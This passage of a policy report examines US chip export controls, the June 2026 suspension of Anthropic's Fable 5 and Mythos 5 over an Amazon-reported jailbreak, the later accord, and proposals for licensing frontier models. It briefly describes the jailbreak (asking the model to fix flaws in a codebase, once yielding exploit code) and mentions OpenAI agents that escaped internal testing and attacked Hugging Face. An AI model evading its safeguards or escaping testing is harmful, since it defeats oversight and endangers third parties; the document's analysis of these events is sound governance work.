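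Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. It thinks smuggling is unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to close the national gap. But 100,000 chips is a very large number for a single developer, and could be more computing power than Horinger has.

If the aim is to keep China's supply of computing power small, licensed sales could undermine the policy more than smuggling. Three million H200s, which are about as fast as H100s but have more memory, would roughly double the computing power available to Chinese companies.

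### What the controls achieve

Even a large gap in computing power doesn't stop Chinese companies from training frontier models. On the same assumption of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip, Horinger could train the example model in about five weeks, compared with two and a half days for Colossus 2. Less mature software would slow Huawei's chips further, but a developer can wait a few extra weeks. The controls still put Chinese developers at some disadvantage, because a company with more chips can run many more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers.

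Chip controls have not given the United States a long lead. Chinese companies have perhaps an eighth of the world's AI computing power, yet the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by months rather than years. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but there is no way to check. At best, the controls have delayed the spread of the dangerous abilities they were meant to keep out of reach.

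Tighter controls also have a long-term drawback, because they give China a stronger reason to build a complete chip industry of its own. China's government threatened countermeasures the day after the Commerce Department announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Barnett's plan for restraining AI depends on governments tracking every new chip, which is feasible because so few factories make them. A second supply chain outside American influence would make that harder.

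Belfield would use chips as an incentive instead. Only countries that regulated frontier training and accepted international inspections could buy the best chips. That offer is attractive only while buyers have no good alternative, so Huawei's slow progress gives governments some years to make it. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, but countries get no reward for overseeing their own AI developers.

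## What happened when the US government restricted access to leading models in 2026?

The Commerce Department has mainly used export law to keep AI chips away from China. In June 2026 it applied the same law to two finished models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either.

Some of what happened is documented in Trump's executive order of June 2, two Commerce Department letters that journalists and lawyers have quoted, and Anthropic's statements. Much of the rest comes from officials and company sources who spoke to reporters anonymously, often to defend their own side.

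The model names also cause confusion because some news stories use "Mythos" for any of three models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came out on June 9 and share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners.

### From Mythos Preview to the June order

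The Pentagon had recently labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, but by mid-April other agencies were asking whether they could use the company's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

Officials also cared about who else got the model. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the administration objected to a plan that would have brought the total to about 120 organizations. The administration later approved a list of 111, many of them foreign, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. News accounts named SK Telecom,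 which says there is no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that this episode damaged trust and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the security problem that became known in June was only part of the reason for the order.

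Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order on frontier models. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the capabilities of Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so officials could no longer treat the problem as limited to one company. The May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a covered model before other trusted partners got it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says some people in the industry wanted 14 days.

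Trump planned to sign the draft on May 21 but called it off, telling reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). David Sacks, his former AI czar, and several technology executives had reportedly phoned him to object (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The version he signed on June 2 cut the 90 days to 30.

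### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The order gave officials 60 days to set up the classified test of hacking ability, including a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework based on the test. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose which trusted partners get the model early.

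In the text that the White House published, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. Some news reports instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, officials could first see it on August 2, about two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also be within the framework.

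The licensing clause says only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI models. It doesn't stop an agency from requiring a license under another law, and a separate clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The order also directs officials to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Officials must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This help is aimed at the small organizations that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own programs have struggled to reach.

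### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, before the framework existed. The company had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government of the launch date several times and nobody objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

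The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

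Accounts differ on how many companies had found a problem. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials, and Fox Business reports that five other companies found a workaround. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the NSA looked at Amazon's findings and officials felt they had "proof".

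An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told on a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes. By Anthropic's account, the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that particular exports need a license, without issuing a public rule. Lawyers disagree about whether letting a foreigner use a model counts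 as an export.

The restriction covered a customer in London, a Canadian working in New York and Anthropic's own foreign employees, with no exception for allies. It applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because the deemed export rule treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so the restriction mainly affected people the company had been allowed to serve.

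The order did not bar Americans in the United States from using either model, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign nationals and a hastily built check stopped 99.9%, 100,000 would still have gotten through, and each could have been a violation exposing the company to criminal penalties.

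### Two accounts of the same day

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, although one of the provisions he cited concerns technology that foreign military intelligence services could use. Sacks gave the fullest public explanation in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Lawfare quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

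Anthropic tells it differently on almost every point:

| | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the jailbreak opened up | The dangerous hacking abilities of Mythos | A few minor flaws, already known, that other public models could also find |
| Warning | Officials raised concerns and the company brushed them off | The first call brought a 90-minute deadline and no details |
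| Response | Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

Both sides could be describing the same conversation about a fix. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, officials recall that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". It would have been reasonable for Bessent to hear this as a refusal and for Amodei to think he had only asked for evidence.

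The administration has a fair point about Amodei's response. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for the public. When officials told the company that the public might now have Mythos's abilities, a short pause to check would have harmed it much less than what followed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access".

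Anthropic has the more detailed technical case. On June 12 it said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement left out. When Anthropic gave the same problem to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, all of them produced the same demonstration. Three of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also found the same flaws as Fable 5. If these tests are right, taking Fable 5 offline didn't deprive attackers of anything in Amazon's report.

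Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Her view counts for more than another anonymous quote because she is a named expert who had read the report, though Anthropic chose to show it to her.

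### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, but it was unclear what the company had to do to get the order lifted. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) says one option was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, which may not be possible for any company. Failing that, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said, lifting the order might depend on an "attitude fix". By the next day, the talks had ended without a deal.

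On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter saying he had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026). Listed organizations and their foreign employees no longer needed a license, and neither did Anthropic's foreign staff. The German broadcaster DW noted that the administration hadn't revealed how it would choose the organizations.

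Fable 5, the model involved in the jailbreak, stayed under restriction even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than any filter.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, though some accounts give June 30 for both. Anthropic had already trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognize Amazon's technique. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing center, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick gave a much vaguer public explanation, writing that the government had spent two weeks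 making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The government gained promises from Anthropic of earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research, though part of this continued existing work. These promises go further than what the executive order had asked of any developer.

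Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low for added ability. It might score much higher for ease of use, since the technique seems to have been simple. With a shared scale, Anthropic and the government could have discussed the jailbreak's severity on June 12 instead of arguing about whether Amodei was taking officials seriously. But companies that sell models have a reason to prefer low scores, so the government would need to score some jailbreaks itself.

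### From an order to requests

On the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would launch GPT-5.6 in stages. According to the announcement, quoted in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), OpenAI had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, would start with a few trusted partners, after telling officials who they were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and released GPT-5.6 more widely thirteen days later, on July 9.

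OpenAI did this at the administration's request, not under an order. The request came two weeks after the administration had forced a competitor's best models offline, and OpenAI would have been reckless to ignore it. Altman voiced concern on X about the government choosing who gets access to top models, according to DW.

Google announced on July 21 that it had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. This meant all three leading American developers had let officials see a model early, although the framework was still unfinished.

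On July 17, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says the story's sources were two people familiar with the matter and that the White House called participation "voluntary". Quartz (2026) describes a program named Gold Eagle, under which a central government body would have to approve partners before a company included them in a launch.

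The executive order lets developers "collaborate" with the government to select trusted partners, which fits either account. A case where a company went ahead with a partner that officials had rejected would distinguish the two, but nobody has reported one. Anthropic's October rules, under which it reviews every application for its highest access tier with the government, confirm that officials have some say over the most sensitive uses, but not that they can veto releases.

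### A framework the public can't read

The deadline for the framework was August 1. *'Baffling'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House reviewed a draft on August 4 with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration doesn't plan to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers or what thresholds it uses.

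Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the hacking test itself secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train a model to do badly on questions they had seen, and hostile states could learn what worries the NSA. The executive order presumably made the test classified for these reasons. But the order contains nothing about hiding the rest of the framework, such as how long reviews take, who makes the decision and what a developer can do if it disagrees. Officials could publish all of that without revealing the test questions.

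Secrecy is hardest on developers that have not met with officials. A startup that trains a surprisingly capable model may not know that it should contact the government, while a large company can call the officials it met in August.

### The accord and the task force

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Each company promised to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do, assign a team to make sure the controls work and problems get fixed, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee this work. 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a Chinese state media report, says the companies must pay particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking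 into computer systems in unintended ways.

The accord covers more than the June executive order in two respects. The order's test covers only hacking, not biological or chemical risks. The order also concerns what happens before release, while the accord applies to any company that trains a frontier model. The accord would therefore cover agents that escape during internal testing, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

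Nobody can enforce the accord. It contains no penalties, and the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. The commitments that companies made to Biden in 2023 were similar but did not include the board committee.

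Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much after the summer's hacking incidents. The accord allows for stronger measures, saying that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Congress could fairly easily require an outside audit that a company has already gone through.

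Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force's report is due around mid-February 2027. Intelligence chiefs don't usually consult consumers and religious organizations, and their input may lead the task force to consider questions that a classified hacking test can't address.

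### Fast to impose, slow to lift

The June order showed that the US government can end worldwide access to a leading model less than five hours after its letter arrives, without first seizing anything or going to court. This is important evidence against the doubt that a state could react in time to a dangerous model. The order worked because Anthropic kept the weights private and obeyed, and it would not have worked on an open-weight model.

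Lifting the order took 18 days. Part of that time was spent building and testing the new classifier, and part was spent working out what the government wanted. The letter had come only about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, which left little time to compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models, as Anthropic did afterwards.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one if it unlocked a cyber weapon, yet the order restricted only foreigners. If the jailbreak unlocked nothing new, hundreds of millions of people lost a useful product for no security benefit. Lutnick restricted access by nationality because export law gave him power over foreigners, not because nationality reliably indicated who was dangerous.

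Officials had few formal options between a phone call and a worldwide restriction. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted process for checking technical claims and matching the remedy to the problem. He stresses that this would be a failure even if the government's technical case was sound. The administration did ask for a voluntary fix first, and officials describe the export controls as a last resort. If the government had had the power to order a temporary block on hacking tasks, or to give Anthropic a week to improve its filter, it might have used that instead.

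### What companies and foreign users learned

Other developers could learn from the episode that they should talk to the White House before releasing a powerful model, but not what would satisfy it. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a threat because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration. A month earlier, Axios had reported that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. That comparison was with the Mythos model from April, so the official may have been right about Mythos 5. But competitors had no way to find out where the bar was.

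Congress wasn't much better informed. In a June 18 letter to the Commerce Department, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), House members relied on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts to describe the order's legal form.

Users outside the United States had done nothing wrong and got no warning. Legion LegalTech, an American Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign governments and companies as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". But the administration wants them to build on it, and since July 2025 it has had a program to sell allies packages of American chips, models and tools. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out this conflict.

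Lifting the controls did not restore everyone's access. On June 30, the license requirement was gone, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about when its international Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. The number of foreign customers that have since switched to other suppliers is unknown. A business that had built its product on Fable 5 would have good reason to keep a second model ready, and this alone could cost American companies some sales.

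### The missing evidence

Whether the order was justified depends mostly on what the jailbreak could do, and neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's assessment is public. Anthropic's tests show that other models could match the answers in the report, but they don't rule out that a more persistent user could have gotten more out of Fable 5 with the same technique. "Proof" could mean that the NSA tried this and succeeded, or only that it confirmed Amazon's examples were real.

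No one can say whether the order prevented an attack, either. Fable 5 had been public for three days when it went offline, and Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received no report of a worrying jailbreak leading to harm. That is mildly reassuring about those three days, but it is weak evidence of what skilled attackers would have done with another three weeks.

The administration could clear up much of this by publishing Amazon's report with any working attack code removed. Outside researchers could then run the same prompts on Fable 5 and its rivals to see how unusual the results were. Publication would probably help attackers much less than it would have in June, because Fable 5 now blocks the technique almost every time.

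## Should releasing a powerful model require government approval?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department decided in about a day to bar foreigners from access to Fable 5, on evidence it has never published. Under a licensing regime, officials would make that kind of decision before release, against a known standard, and the developer would have to wait for it. No American law requires such a license. Trump's review framework is voluntary, and the state disclosure laws don't require permission to release a model.

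### How a license would work

The main American proposals contain most of the parts of such a regime. For an invented developer, it might work like this:

1. In January, the developer tells the licensing agency that it plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the legal threshold of 10^26.
2. On June 1, after training, it applies for a license. It must show that the model's risks are acceptable; the agency doesn't have to prove that they aren't.
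3. Examiners repeat the most important tests, try to break the safeguards and check how the company protects the weights.
4. The agency must decide by July 16, 45 days after the application.
5. It can approve, refuse or set conditions. Here it lets vetted security teams use the model at once, but the public has to wait until the developer repairs a filter.
6. The developer can appeal to a panel of technical experts, and then to a federal court.
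7. The license lasts a year. The developer must apply again sooner if it makes a major change, such as publishing the weights.

The threshold comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create federal oversight of frontier developers without requiring them to get a full license. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. This protects small companies from a regulator that keeps extending its reach, but as training methods improve, models as capable as those originally covered could fall below the threshold. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes defining covered models by ability as well as training volume.

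Developers also need to know what they must prove. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have testers examine four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. This list doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act treats a model's risk as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $60 billion of expected benefits and $50 billion of expected harm would pass, even if the harm fell on people other than the customers who benefited.

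A fixed limit on risk would avoid that problem, but it might be impossible to show that a model stays within the limit, because ruling out rare failures takes an enormous number of trials.

If the agency misses its deadline, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint from June, would let the developer release the model, even if the agency was late because it lacked staff or hardware. An agency that Congress underfunded could then let dangerous models through by falling behind. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal, however, would give officials little reason to hurry. A better default might be to let the developer serve vetted users, but not the public, until the agency finishes. Sexton already wants defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first.

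### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Sexton argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Medicines and nuclear technology are closer comparisons, as are aircraft, the example Amodei prefers.

A drug company must show, usually through trials in people, that a drug is safe and effective for a particular use. The molecule then stays the same. A general-purpose model has no particular use, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Drug approval is also far too slow to copy. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European process.

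Aircraft makers must pass technical tests before a new design enters service, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground it later. Amodei wants the government to have the same two powers over AI models. But AI developers lack the century of accidents that taught engineers why aircraft fail, and a model's safeguards must withstand hackers who deliberately look for ways around them, a different problem from building an aircraft to withstand storms. The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators faulted the agency's oversight of the company. An AI regulator with fewer experts than the developers would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

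An operator needs a license before it runs a nuclear reactor, even if it isn't selling electricity yet, and inspectors work at the plant. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, borrows from this system. Under its proposal, federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and publish the levels within six months. The comparison fails once people have downloaded a model's weights, because a regulator can shut down a reactor but can't recall those copies.

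### Who would decide, and who could say no

Several leading companies now accept compulsory government testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for it before the release of models at the "true frontier". OpenAI's June blueprint also calls for compulsory testing before release, once CAISI, the government's testing center, is ready.

OpenAI and Amodei disagree about what should happen when a model does badly. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend fixes but not stop a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Under Amodei's, the government could block or reverse a release because of any of his four risks, with protections against political favoritism. OpenAI's plan relies on public pressure, since a company that ignored a bad report would risk losing customers and facing lawsuits. That pressure could work for a flaw that officials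 can explain, but it would work badly if they found a danger they couldn't describe without helping attackers.

Congress has not settled the question either. In June, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The FRONTIER Act turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It has three sponsors from each party, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since July 23, when the House referred it to two committees.

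John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill in September. On September 10, senators were reported to be considering introducing it the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*), but four days later there was still no public text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles on October 7 (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Another bill, the American AI Security Act of September 18, would also add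 mandatory requirements (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

The table also includes the statutory review agency that Rasser proposed after the June restrictions.

| Proposal | Trigger | Examiner | Power to block | State law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The most capable models | CAISI | None | Overrides laws on the same risks |
| Amodei | Training compute | A government agency or approved private testers | Yes, for four risks | No override among the measures he lists |
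| Great American AI Act draft | Large frontier developers | Licensed private verifiers | No decision required before release | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending for the heavier duties | Licensed private verifiers | Only by emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
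| Senate draft | The most advanced abilities | In dispute | Yes, with a challenge in federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Sexton | Training volume and ability | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Yes | Not discussed |
| Rasser | Frontier models that raise national security questions | A new federal agency | Emergency remedies | Focuses on federal and allied review |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard level | Federal examiners inside the companies | Not specified | Not discussed |

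Sexton criticizes both House texts because neither requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release. The FRONTIER Act forbids large developers to build or run a frontier model without registering, but to register they only have to file a statement and pay a fee. A developer that failed to register would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

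All three congressional texts would override some state laws. The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act draft applies to laws on how companies develop models, not on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law must replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to its September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

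Londono's argument is strong for licenses, because requiring fifty separate approvals for one online product would be absurd, but it is weaker for a federal law that requires no approval. The FRONTIER Act would displace the California, New York and Illinois disclosure laws. States could still enforce laws that don't single out AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations. But the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill drops the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers. An employee who reports an incident in confidence could therefore still lose their job for it.

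### When the mistakes are worth it

Any licensing agency will sometimes hold a harmless model and sometimes release a dangerous one. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous, and the agency holds every model that its test flags. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. On average, the agency holds 6.7 models, of which 1.8 (27%) are dangerous and 4.9 are harmless, and it releases 0.2 dangerous ones.

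Most of the held models are harmless because harmless models are far more common. The agency could give the 6.7 held models a second test. If this test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, the agency would end up holding about 1.9 models, 87% of them dangerous. But it would also clear another 0.18 dangerous models, raising the total missed from 0.2 to 0.38.

Whether the license is worth having depends on what each mistake costs. It pays off if:

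1.8 × cost of a miss > 4.9 × cost of a wrongful hold + 100 × cost of the routine wait

Suppose a wrongful hold costs the company and its customers $500 million, and each model's 30-day wait for its test costs $100 million. The right side is then $2.45 billion plus $10 billion, or $12.45 billion. Dividing by 1.8 shows that the license is worth it if a miss costs more than about $6.9 billion.

That cost is an average, since a dangerous model won't necessarily cause a disaster. If a missed model had a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, a miss would cost $10 billion on average and the license would be worthwhile. At 0.5% it would cost $5 billion, and the license would do more harm than good.

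| Share of models that are dangerous | Wait for every model | A miss must cost at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 10 days | $3.2 billion |
| 2% | 30 days | $6.9 billion |
| 2% | 90 days | $18 billion |
| 0.1% | 30 days | $139 billion |

In this example, the routine wait costs four times as much as the wrongful holds, so cutting it from 30 days to 10 would save more than eliminating every false alarm. The share of models that are dangerous matters even more. Nobody knows this share, but it is presumably highest among the handful of most capable models, which is a good reason to require licenses only for those few.

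### Finding examiners who know enough and stay independent

CAISI has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, the figure in the original Great American AI Act draft. If developers submitted 30 models a year, that would raise funding per model from $500,000 to about $3.3 million, still very little compared with the cost of training one. OpenAI suggests giving CAISI special hiring powers and access to classified computers, and making testing compulsory only once CAISI can handle it. Building capacity first is sensible, but without a firm date in the law, Congress could postpone compulsory testing indefinitely by not funding CAISI adequately. A 2025 bill would instead have made the Energy Department responsible for approval. The department already has supercomputers and experience with national security research, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress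 would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed private verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan was good enough. Unlike the inspectors now at OpenAI and Anthropic, these verifiers would have a legal right to the evidence.

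Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward leniency, because developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks likewise paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Under the bill, officials could order a repeat assessment and would have to revoke the license of a verifier that overlooked serious weaknesses. But victims of a disaster could rarely sue the verifier, because they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. If officials assigned verifiers to developers and paid the verifiers from a common fund, that would remove much of the incentive to be lenient.

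The broader worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large developers might welcome rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. A $20 million license would equal 0.1% of revenue for a company that earned $20 billion, but 40% for one that earned $50 million. Unlike a license that depended only on training compute, the FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for the biggest developers.

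Rasser replies that having no agency also invites capture. He cites an incident in June, when one company's unverified claim about another's product helped take two models offline worldwide. This shows that the current system is open to private influence, but it doesn't show that a permanent agency would resist it better. That depends partly on who appoints the regulator. The online analysis *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the commerce secretary would choose the official in charge without Senate confirmation. The secretary would also issue the emergency orders, so a president who wanted to favor one developer would need the cooperation of very few people.

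### Slow approval and Chinese competition

Officials take the blame when a product they approved causes a disaster, but rarely when they delay a beneficial one, so they tend to ask for more tests. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. Amodei himself complains that drug regulators are too skeptical and wants them to accept more evidence from AI simulations. An AI regulator could easily develop the same habits. A legal deadline and a clear rule about which updates need a new review would help. Rasser also proposes mutual recognition among allies, which could spare a developer from repeating tests in London and Tokyo.

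A short wait before release would probably reduce the United States' technical lead over China only slightly, because the developer could keep using the model internally and start training the next one. The developer would lose some revenue that might have paid for chips. Requiring a license before training would slow it down much more.

More seriously, Chinese developers may publish the weights of a model with the same dangerous ability. Suppose a dangerous American model would cause harm at a steady rate for two years, and a comparable open model appears after six months. Keeping the American model off the market would then prevent only a quarter of the harm, and the break-even cost of a miss in the 30-day example would rise from $6.9 billion to about $28 billion. A license could still be worthwhile for the worst dangers, but the case for it weakens as open models catch up.

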